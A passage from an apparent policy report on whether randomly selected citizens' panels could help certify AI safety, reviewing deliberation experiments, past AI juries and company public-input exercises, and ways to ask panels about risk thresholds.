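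A later Korean panel produced a much larger majority, but anti-nuclear groups still rejected the result. In 2020, 81.4% of a residents' panel supported more storage at the Wolsong nuclear plant, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. The groups called the process hasty and invalid, and complained that it had excluded people in the nearby city of Ulsan. A large majority within a panel doesn't resolve an objection about who was on it. An AI model may have users in a hundred countries, so a national panel on its safety would be open to the same complaint.

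### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

France's convention met from October 2019 to June 2020, with 150 members chosen by lot. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The members produced 149 proposals, and Macron said he would take up all but three, or 98%. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a later count by the researcher Dimitri Courant, which found that the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and watered down or otherwise modified another 37%, leaving about 10% intact.

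Macron was announcing which proposals he meant to take forward, while Courant was recording what became of them. People can also disagree about whether a single proposal was adopted. If members ask for a ban within five years and the government introduces one in ten years, with exemptions, a minister will count the proposal as adopted, while a campaigner will say it was badly weakened.

The members' own view was closer to Courant's. At their last session, in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. But polls found that most people opposed lowering the motorway speed limit to 110 kilometers an hour, one of the three proposals that Macron set aside, so a government that overrides a panel may sometimes be siding with the public.

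Moon's promise was much easier to keep than Macron's. Moon had agreed to follow the panel's choice between two options, and anyone could check whether he did. Macron had committed to a long list of proposals before seeing it, and many of them needed new laws. A certifier would do better to follow Moon's example by asking the panel a narrow question, and only when it could accept either answer.

### Experiments on people who lost

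Neither case can show how people would have reacted to the same decision without a panel. Researchers have studied this by giving people made-up news about a decision and varying the account of how it was made.

Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish adults whether they wanted a universal basic income of €200 a week, then told them to imagine that the final decision had gone against them. A third read that there had been no citizens' assembly. Another third read that an assembly had recommended the outcome they opposed and that the final decision followed this advice. The rest read that an assembly had taken their side and been overruled. Half of each group read that parliament made the final decision, and half read that voters made it in a referendum. Everyone then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

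Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, ran a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Some read about an imaginary panel of 50 citizens that recommended two ways to spend €10 million on transport. The regional government adopted both recommendations, one or neither, depending on the version. A comparison group read that the government had decided after internal discussions.

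The two experiments used different rating scales, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of the scale's full length.

| Compared with the same kind of decision without a panel | Ireland, fairness | Ireland, acceptance | Flanders, fairness | Flanders, acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's advice followed | +9.6 | +5.8 | +10.7 | +7.5 |
| Panel's advice rejected | +4.5 | +1.4 (could be chance) | −10.7 | −8.8 |

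In the first row, Irish respondents who lost the decision and learned that an assembly of ordinary citizens had disagreed with them still thought the process fairer than people who lost without an assembly. Most of this benefit was among respondents with little trust in politicians. But holding a referendum instead of a parliamentary vote had a larger effect than an assembly, raising perceived fairness by about 15% of the scale and acceptance by about 12%. People seem to value voting themselves more than knowing that a sample of citizens had a say.

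The Irish sample had too few people with little education or little interest in politics, and the Flemish sample came from a volunteer survey panel that was older, more male and more educated than the region's population.

### When an authority ignores its panel

The experiments disagree on the second row of the table. In Ireland, an overruled assembly still made the process seem somewhat fairer than no assembly. In Flanders, people who read that the government had ignored its panel rated the process as less fair, were less willing to accept the result, and trusted the government slightly less than people who read about no panel.

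The results may differ because of who overruled the panel. In the Irish scenario, it was either parliament or the voters, and which one made no clear difference. In the Flemish scenario, the government rejected advice it had asked for and chose two measures of its own, which looks more high-handed. Irish people may also expect less, because they have seen several real assemblies whose proposals governments sometimes acted on and sometimes dropped. An AI company that convened a panel and then ignored it would be closer to the Flemish case, because it too would be rejecting advice it had asked for.

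Van Dijk and Lefevere describe an older experiment that suggests how the damage happens. Someone split $20 with a participant, keeping $17 and handing over $3. Participants who had a chance to speak beforehand thought the other person less fair than those who had not. Being asked for an opinion raises expectations, which makes the same low offer look worse.

The Flemish figures allow a rough calculation for an authority that is deciding whether to hold a panel. Acceptance rose by 0.45 points on the seven-point scale when the government adopted everything, and fell by 0.53 when it adopted nothing. If *p* is the probability of full adoption and the only alternative is to ignore the panel, the expected change is:

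0.45p − 0.53(1 − p)

This is positive only if *p* is more than 0.53 ÷ 0.98, or about 54%. An authority that expects to reject the advice about half the time should not hold a panel to make its decision more acceptable, though it might have other reasons to hold one.

Partial adoption, which is common in practice, did not increase support either. When the Flemish government followed one of two recommendations in the experiment, support was 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than with no panel, depending on the measure. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 panels in which authorities implemented all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50%, and none in about 10%. If each outcome had the same effect as in the experiment, the average change in acceptance across those panels would be close to zero, between about −0.03 and +0.05 points. This estimate is crude because it applies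 reactions to one imaginary transport budget to very different panels, but it suggests that the average panel would do little to increase public acceptance.

Sometimes an authority should override a panel anyway, because the members may have relied on a faulty test or recommended something unlawful, such as tolerating discrimination against a small group. Explaining the reasons in public might limit the damage, but Van Dijk and Lefevere leave that question to future research.

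### The result, the members and the publicity

People judge a panel partly by whether they like its answer. Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, showed 2,039 Germans pairs of imaginary panels with randomly varied features and asked which of each pair they preferred. A panel was 6.5 percentage points more likely to win support if its conclusion matched the respondent's opinion. Giving it the power to make binding decisions, rather than recommendations, reduced support by about 2.5 points. In the later study of the United States, Ireland and Finland, binding power reduced support by 4.1 points, and respondents in all three countries preferred panels that included politicians and other officials alongside citizens. A veto over the release of AI models would give a panel more power than most people seem comfortable with.

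A real assembly in Luxembourg produced a similar pattern. In 2022, 100 people met over five weekends and made 56 recommendations on climate policy. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, then surveyed 1,777 residents about five of the strictest ones, such as higher carbon taxes. Agreement with a proposal best predicted whether someone would accept its implementation. Among those who disagreed, people who considered climate assemblies fair were more willing to accept it. This fits the idea that a good process helps people accept decisions they oppose, but the survey did not randomly assign opinions of assemblies, so the link may have another cause. For example, people who are generally trusting might both think well of an assembly and accept a tax they dislike.

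*How minipublics can help democracy*, by van Dijk, Pow and Marien, reports that outsiders also give more support to a panel and its conclusions when they see people like themselves on it. In an experiment with 1,308 people, Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025) found that small biases in a panel's membership reduced the gain in perceived legitimacy, and large ones could eliminate it. Panels often attract too many educated people, as the American nanotechnology forum did, and critics of its conclusions have good reason to point that out.

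A panel can't make a decision more acceptable to people who never hear of the panel. In the three-country survey, between 13% and 20% of respondents said they knew about panels of this kind. In experiments this problem doesn't arise, because every participant reads about a panel. If a panel raised acceptance by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale among those who heard of it, and one adult in five did, the average gain among all adults would be 0.09 points.

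*Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) tested how different information affected trust in a real Finnish citizens' jury on climate policy, using a sample of 2,992 people. Reading the jury's recommendations and the reasons for them raised trust. Information about who organized the jury, how it chose its members and what it learned from experts had no effect on general trust in it. Some of these procedural details did raise trust among people critical of ambitious climate policy, who had the most cause for suspicion. Organizers tend to publicize that members were chosen by lottery and heard a balanced set of witnesses, but a certifier with room for one page about its panel should probably spend most of it on the panel's reasons.

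The research is still young. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a review by van der Does and Jacquet, covered 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018 and called the evidence for most effects beyond the panel tentative. Newer experiments are larger and better designed, but nearly all measure people's opinions a few minutes after they read a short text.

### From political decisions to a technical certificate

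A safety certificate includes a factual claim that an accident can show to be wrong, whereas people can reasonably disagree about a basic income indefinitely. Most people also have no prior opinion on how often a safeguard should be allowed to fail, so there may be fewer committed opponents of the decision to win over than on climate or nuclear power.

The closest evidence is an experiment in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham 2026), presented in September. It covered 42 policy issues and 2,376 people, and compared citizens' assemblies with five other sources of advice: experts, public meetings, written consultations, opinion polls and interest groups. Advice from an assembly made a decision seem more legitimate than no outside advice, but assemblies ranked in the middle, below experts and written consultations. Stressing that an assembly was representative, or that it deliberated,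 made no noticeable difference.

Graham also found that advice improved perceived legitimacy most among people who disliked the outcome, but did not make them more willing to accept it. The Irish and Flemish experiments found that acceptance did rise when authorities followed the panel, though less than fairness did. Each of those experiments dealt with a single issue, so Graham's result is probably the better guide to how the public would respond to a panel on a new subject.

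If experts raise perceived legitimacy more than assemblies do across 42 ordinary policy issues, experts may well have a larger advantage on AI testing. The German experiment partly supports this. Of its four topics, respondents thought panels least suitable for cryptocurrency, which was highly technical and not much in the news. Goldberg and Bächtiger suggest that people doubted whether their fellow citizens were qualified to discuss it. But respondents were happy for panels to handle measures to cut emissions, which are also technical, so the result may reflect opinions of cryptocurrency itself.

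A certifier could normally use both experts and a panel, with expert assessors running the tests and the panel advising on the threshold. It is unclear whether adding a panel makes the public more likely to accept a decision when experts are involved. An experiment could test this by describing the same AI certificate to all participants and varying whether they are told that a panel helped set the threshold.

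An experiment on AI certification should also vary whether the certifier is stricter or more lenient than the panel advised. In the Flemish experiment the government swapped one transport project for another, so neither choice was the cautious one. With an AI model, the certifier might approve a release that the panel considered too risky, or refuse one that the panel would have allowed. People may well forgive a regulator for being stricter than its panel but not for being more lenient. If so, a certifier could keep some freedom to overrule the panel without losing much public acceptance, by announcing beforehand that it would accept no more risk than the panel's threshold and might accept less.

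## What lay panels on AI have shown so far

No lay panel appears to have set a risk threshold for a real AI system or reviewed a real safety assessment. Members of the public have discussed AI many times, but organizers have usually asked them broad questions, such as what governments should do about it. AI companies have mostly asked them how a chatbot should behave. Two British citizens' juries came closest to certification in 2019, when they had to decide how much accuracy to give up in an AI system so that its decisions could be explained.

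### The 2019 juries on accuracy and explanation

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), was preparing guidance on how organizations should explain AI decisions to the people they affect. It and a publicly funded patient safety research center in Manchester paid for two juries, which *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes. One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry. Each had 18 members, who received £500 each for five days. The organizers recruited mainly through a job website and chose members from 451 applicants to roughly match the English population on age, sex, ethnicity, education and comfort with automated decisions.

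One witness argued for accuracy, another argued for explanations, and others gave neutral evidence. The jurors then considered four hypothetical uses of AI and, in each case, voted for one of three systems.

| Use of AI | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
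| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, jurors wanted a fast and correct answer and thought the explanation could come later. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came out. In the other two cases, jurors thought people could use an explanation to challenge a decision or to do better next time. They also worried more about bias in the data.

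These votes are more useful to a certifier than a list of values because the jurors had to weigh explanation against accuracy. In 100 stroke diagnoses, the most accurate system would make five mistakes and the fully explained one 25, and no juror thought a full explanation was worth the 20 extra mistakes. For decisions about offenders, 28 of the 36 jurors would accept at least ten more mistakes in 100 to get some explanation. The fully explained system came first in that vote, but in a two-way vote it would have lost to the partly explained one by 21 to 15 if the eight jurors who chose the most accurate system had preferred a partial explanation to a full one.

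The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) lists features of a decision that may have influenced the jurors, including its urgency, its impact, the scope for bias and whether the person affected can change anything next time. A certifier could base requirements on these features. A tool that shortlists job applicants might have to show rejected applicants which criteria they failed to meet, while a tool that diagnoses strokes could be certified without explaining individual diagnoses if it met a high standard of accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues also conclude that the rules should differ by field, and that citizens may not want a universal right to an explanation.

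The findings informed practical guidance that the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance advises organizations to consider the context and the effects on individuals and society, but it doesn't set a pass mark for accuracy.

The two juries also differed on one question even though they had the same evidence and facilitators. For job applicants, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the partly explained system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three systems. A regulator that convened only the Coventry jury would have thought informed citizens largely agreed.

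The organizers invented the accuracy figures to make the choices clear. The ICO acknowledges that some experts reject the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, because developers can often explain an accurate system. It also acknowledges that the jurors may have heard too much about accuracy and too little about robustness. The choice of witnesses may also have affected the results. Witnesses in the medical cases included a kidney patient and a support worker from a stroke charity, but those in the other two cases were people who would use the system, such as recruitment agency staff, rather than people it would be used to assess.

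Nobody asked the jurors whether they believed the 95% figure, though an assessor would check that first. But the jurors did find a weakness in the kidney system. Hospitals have few results for patients who were too ill for a transplant, so a system that learned from past transplants might misjudge whether they would benefit from one. Statisticians call this selection bias, a kind of flaw the nanotechnology surveys never tested for. A witness may have prompted the idea, so this is encouraging evidence, but not proof, that jurors can find such flaws themselves.

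### Requests for audits and flight recorders

An earlier British jury considered the broader question of under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. The Royal Society of Arts (RSA) convened between 25 and 29 people for four days in 2018. The AI company DeepMind funded the jury, but the jurors still asked for outside checks on companies that build or use AI. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, they wanted independent, external audits and, for recruitment software, an outside body to set and enforce guidelines for employers.

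The People's Panel on AI met in the first week of November 2023, the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data, a British organization that campaigns for a public voice in decisions about data, organized the panel with support from the Mozilla Foundation and others. *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), by HVM, the firm that ran the discussions, describes a plan for 12 members chosen at random by the Sortition Foundation. Members attended public events held alongside the summit and questioned experts.

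*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists seven recommendations. The panel wanted a global governing body that included citizens, and a British system in which experts supply evidence and citizens help make decisions. Its most useful idea for a certifier was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. The recorder would protect a company's intellectual property, but others could open it when something went wrong. An assessor could check whether a system keeps such a record and whether the record is complete. One could have helped METR's investigators after the attack on Hugging Face, because the first transcripts OpenAI gave them had gaps.

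The panel also said it had wanted to hear more about practical safety systems for dealing with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Its members were therefore interested in the kind of risk that frontier evaluators study, as well as in jobs and social media. But the panel had no official sponsor, so no authority had to respond to its advice.

A larger panel of 40 people met in Switzerland for four days over two weekends in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized it with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organizers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 survey responses, and that 177 of the respondents volunteered to take part.

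The members' 20 proposals included legislation and an independent audit body that would check companies and users against criteria for good practice and award a label. In effect, they were asking for AI certification. However, they did not write the criteria or say how much risk a labeled system could carry. They also wanted limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own, but gave no test or figure for those limits. They had chosen five large subjects, including employment and copyright, so they had little time to be more specific about any of them.

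The assembly also illustrates the risk of steering. An EPFL AI Center professor gave the opening presentation and spoke again on the second day. The members later requested lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example, and on average said they had become more favorable to AI. This doesn't show that EPFL swayed them, since many probably arrived with a good opinion of it. In the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality highly. The center described the proposals as a basis for further discussion, and no public authority had promised to act on them.

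### Public input at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

AI companies have collected opinions from many more people, usually without letting them question witnesses or discuss the issues together. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for an AI chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the results became 75 principles, which the researchers compared with Anthropic's existing 58.

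Anthropic calls such a list a constitution. During training, a model judges and revises its answers according to the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. They report that the public version scored better on BBQ, a test for social bias, and equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The models are long obsolete, but the experiment showed that public input could change a model's measured behavior without making it less capable. None of these tests measured whether a safeguard would hold against an attacker.

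Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from this work into the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in 2024. Its next large exercise was a survey in late 2025 that asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their thoughts and feelings on AI. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. The sample was about 50 times larger than in the earlier work, but hopes are much harder to turn into a requirement than votes on a rule.

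In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI then collected opinions itself for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 difficult prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

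OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not show the final proposals to the participants to check that it had understood them. It also said it would be less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules, especially those at platform level, which users and outside developers cannot override. Public opinion was therefore likely to have the least influence on the strictest limits, which matter most for safety. OpenAI had some reason for caution, because participants had judged individual answers without considering, for example, whether a permissive rule could help someone manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

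Meta's community forums were closer to real panels. In 2023, Meta worked with Stanford University researchers who run deliberative polls to hold a forum on generative AI, where about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* credits Meta's forum with changing opinions and increasing trust in democratic processes. But as the nanotechnology forum showed, a change of opinion is little evidence of whether people can judge a safety test.

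*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) calls the Anthropic and Meta exercises "initial steps" toward democratic control of AI. In each of these exercises, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

### Public comments and the Citizens' Track

Governments have mostly asked the public for written comments on AI, with little effect on policy. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations in *Lost in Translation*. The United States received 326 comments on whether developers should release the internal parameters of powerful models, Australia received 510 on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on a national AI plan. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response.

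Colombia is the clearest case. Officials allowed just over a week for comments and published the final plan six days after the deadline. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had included relevant suggestions, but they found that the plan had the same structure and content as the draft, with no changes marked. The verdict seems a little harsh on Australia, which held public meetings, published a detailed response and linked its temporary expert group on AI safeguards to requests in the comments. But written comments come from whoever chooses to send them, and in Colombia more than half came from academics. These consultations therefore show that governments can easily ignore unstructured comments, but they are weaker evidence of how governments would treat a panel's answer to a narrow question.

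A coalition that includes Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants to give citizens a more permanent place in AI governance. It published a white paper on July 6, 2026, at the start of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks the leaders of such meetings to create "docking points", where the leaders would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberations around the world. Many of these results would come from local community assemblies. The plan also mentions "community audit" as a way to hold AI developers and governments accountable, which is closer to certification.

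The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) draws on a collection of case studies that, by its own count, covers more than 80 public exercises on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants. Since so many people have taken part, the lack of panels on actual safety assessments probably has more to do with what organizers have chosen to ask than with any difficulty in finding willing citizens.

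By September, the Citizens' Track on AI was still running workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies, and had sent recommendations to the UN for its next dialogue. The track is still a plan, as is Landemore and Tang's proposed global assembly.

### AI agents that stand in for people

Panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers are testing whether AI can take the members' places. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a team from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 746 Americans an AI agent that interviewed them and then argued for their views in a discussion with other agents, where the group had to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities.

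Each participant also tried two other methods. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, with four AI agents playing invented people. In the other, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On a ten-point scale, participants rated their own participation 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1.

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from one of three satisfaction measures, and the other two give lower figures. The table shows how far each method scored above the single model, in standard deviations.

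| Measure | Agent | Taking part in person | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Researchers can check such agents by asking people whether their agent represented them accurately, and participants in this study generally said yes. They can also compare the budget a person wanted with the one the group chose. If someone wants to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group settles on 25% for each priority, the two budgets overlap by 80%. The team used this overlap to measure influence in 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences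 in numbers, and when they spoke later. Someone who knew this could write instructions that would pull the result their way. Four in five human participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

The experiment did not test whether agents reach the same conclusions as the people they represent would reach after questioning witnesses and talking to one another, which is the most important check. The "in person" participants talked only to AI agents. They split evenly when asked to compare their agent with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried.

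An earlier stage of the research gives some reason to doubt that agents would match a human panel. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of AI agents, the agents playing invented people agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because they needed a task on which the agents would disagree. South Australia's jurors, by contrast, were still divided after six days. A certifier that asked such agents about a risk threshold might mistake their quick agreement for public consensus.

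People also change their minds when they deliberate. Participants' preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but neither version included witnesses or other people. A short interview gives an agent little basis for predicting how the person it represents would react to unexpected evidence, such as learning that testers had counted borderline answers as harmless.

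Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. They suggest that agents could deliberate over private information that companies can't share with ordinary people, which might help with the secrecy that makes lay panels hard to use in certification. But people who can't see that information can't check whether their agent understood it or represented them well. The choice of model also matters, because agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence in the experiment than those on any of the other four models. If agents helped decide whether an AI company's model was safe, they might well run on a model from that company or a competitor.

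## Which certification tasks a panel could take on

Deciding from a test report whether a model is safe requires several judgments. Ordinary people are much better placed to make some of these judgments than others, so each step of certification needs its own assessment of whether a lay panel could do it.

### Choosing the harms that count

AI companies now largely decide for themselves which harms to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the companies monitored only two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and most did not explain why they had left others out. None scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet.

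A panel could say which omissions matter to the public, but it would need a list to start from. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 24 AI risks, which 272 experts rated by probability and severity in a three-round Delphi study. In this method, experts answer separately, see how the group answered, and can then revise their views.

The main danger is that members will pick whichever harms are easiest to picture. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize the public, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A certifier could limit this problem by letting the panel add harms to the experts' list but not remove any.

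There is moderate evidence that panels can do this job. The French panel on GM crops, for example, raised the question of liability, which the earlier public debate had largely neglected. It is less clear that assessors would act on a panel's answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists turning public involvement at this stage into concrete changes in risk management as an unsolved problem.

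### Questions about test coverage

A panel can ask what the tests leave out, although choosing the tests takes expertise. The Structured What-If Technique, a method from safety engineering, might suit this task. A group works through prompts such as "timing" and "amount" and asks "what if" about each. Panel members might ask what happens if an attacker spends a month on the model instead of an afternoon, or uses 50 accounts instead of one. Questions about access would be especially useful, because Ziosi and colleagues find that companies focus on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to how people will access and use it.

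Members would need a plain list of what the assessors tested, for how long and in which languages, and which tests they considered and rejected. They would also need an independent critic, or they would probably miss whatever the assessors had missed. Some of their suggestions would waste time, so assessors should be free to decline them and publish the reason. There is little evidence that panels can do this job. The best example is from 2019, when British jurors noticed selection bias in a kidney-matching system, but a witness may have prompted them.

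### Running the tests

Panels should not run or interpret tests. No study has shown that they can, and the usual remedy for a doubtful result is a second assessor. A panel could still ask whether the assessors had protected their risk estimates from commercial pressure. Companies have a reason to produce low estimates once a risk threshold exists, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests giving different assessors different parts of the problem. One might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it, so that no single person controls the total risk estimate.

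### Risk thresholds

Other industries often state thresholds as numbers. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that make harm more or less likely.

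Stelling and colleagues found that none of the companies they reviewed had documented how it decided what risk to tolerate, and almost none had sought outside guidance or public input. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the companies set a measurable limit on how often its safeguards could fail.

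Several specialists think companies should not set the tolerable level of risk alone. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should in principle set it through democratically legitimate processes, and that companies should consult the public in the meantime. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), American safety thresholds have historically come from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts, who generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds and that neither companies nor governments should do so alone. These sources support wider participation, but elected politicians or a committee of interest groups could provide that too. The argument for a panel chosen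 by lottery therefore has to rest on its independence and the time its members can give to the question.

A certifier that copies a risk threshold from another industry still makes a value judgment when it chooses which threshold to copy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found that most regulators appear to copy thresholds from other industries, while a few infer one from the risks people already take, or weigh costs against benefits. But existing thresholds vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

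### Why small probabilities are difficult

People learn very little about rare events from experience. Someone who lives for 50 years beside a plant with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an explosion has about a 95% chance of never seeing one (0.999⁵⁰). For a plant with a 1-in-100,000 annual chance, the figure is 99.95%. Both plants will probably seem safe, although one is a hundred times as likely to explode in a given year.

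A probability alone does little to help lay people judge a small risk. In an experiment published in 2001, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to judge the danger from a chemical plant. People who saw a single figure gave similar answers whether the annual risk of death was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. They could tell such risks apart only when the researchers described other risks in some detail for comparison.

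People also differ widely in their estimates of how likely a disaster is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The gap has several possible causes, since the audience had chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of writing a figure, and answered more than two years later. But it is still a good reason to leave estimates to assessors and ask a panel only how much risk it would tolerate.

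Answers about tolerance also depend heavily on the question. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Yet only half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is 300,000 times higher, in exchange for solving climate change and extending life by 20 years. If the other half would have accepted the trade, at least 44% of respondents expected AI to be as safe as flying but would also have accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe.

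Respondents weren't necessarily being inconsistent, since an enormous benefit can justify a larger risk. But a certifier could not treat either answer as the public's threshold, although Noetel's headline figure uses the aviation answer that way. A more useful question in the survey specified a trade-off, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

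### Four ways to ask

Suppose a certifier wants to know how much risk the public would accept of an AI model causing a week-long shutdown of a region's hospitals.

| Way of asking | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | What annual probability of a shutdown would you accept? | Assessors can use the answer directly | Members may not feel the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 |
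| A choice between scenarios | Would you release the model now, with one extra shutdown expected every 100 years, or in two years, with one every 1,000? | Members have to say what they would give up | The answer depends on which scenarios the organizers write |
| A comparison with accepted risks | Should the risk be lower than the risk from a chemical plant? | Members can picture the risk | The other risk may bring different benefits, or fall on people who chose it |
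| Conditions for release | What would have to be in place before the public could use it? | Members need no feel for probabilities | Nobody knows how much risk remains once the company meets the conditions |

Scenarios look best for the main question. The 2019 juries chose between three described systems and gave a regulator clear votes, although the smallest error rate they considered was 5%, far above the risks at issue here. Organizers could use comparisons to help members understand each scenario, and ask about conditions wherever members accept a risk only reluctantly. Analysts would then work out the implied number and show it to members, who could object if it was not what they meant.

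The scenarios need to describe absolute harm. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, 5% more fatal heart attacks would be a much greater loss than 5% more fatal shark attacks. They also need a fixed baseline. Companies often measure the extra risk from a new model against their previous model or a competitor's, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow without anyone noticing. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1¹⁰).

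A panel that cannot agree on a single risk threshold could use two, as many industries do. Risks above the upper threshold are forbidden, and risks below the lower one are allowed. Between them, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The middle band can cover the risks that members would accept only on conditions.

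### The final decision

If the panel has done its work on thresholds, it should have little left to decide about most models, because the certifier compares the assessors' estimate with the threshold and many cases will be clear. A panel could still help when the best estimate is below the threshold but the top of the plausible range is above it.

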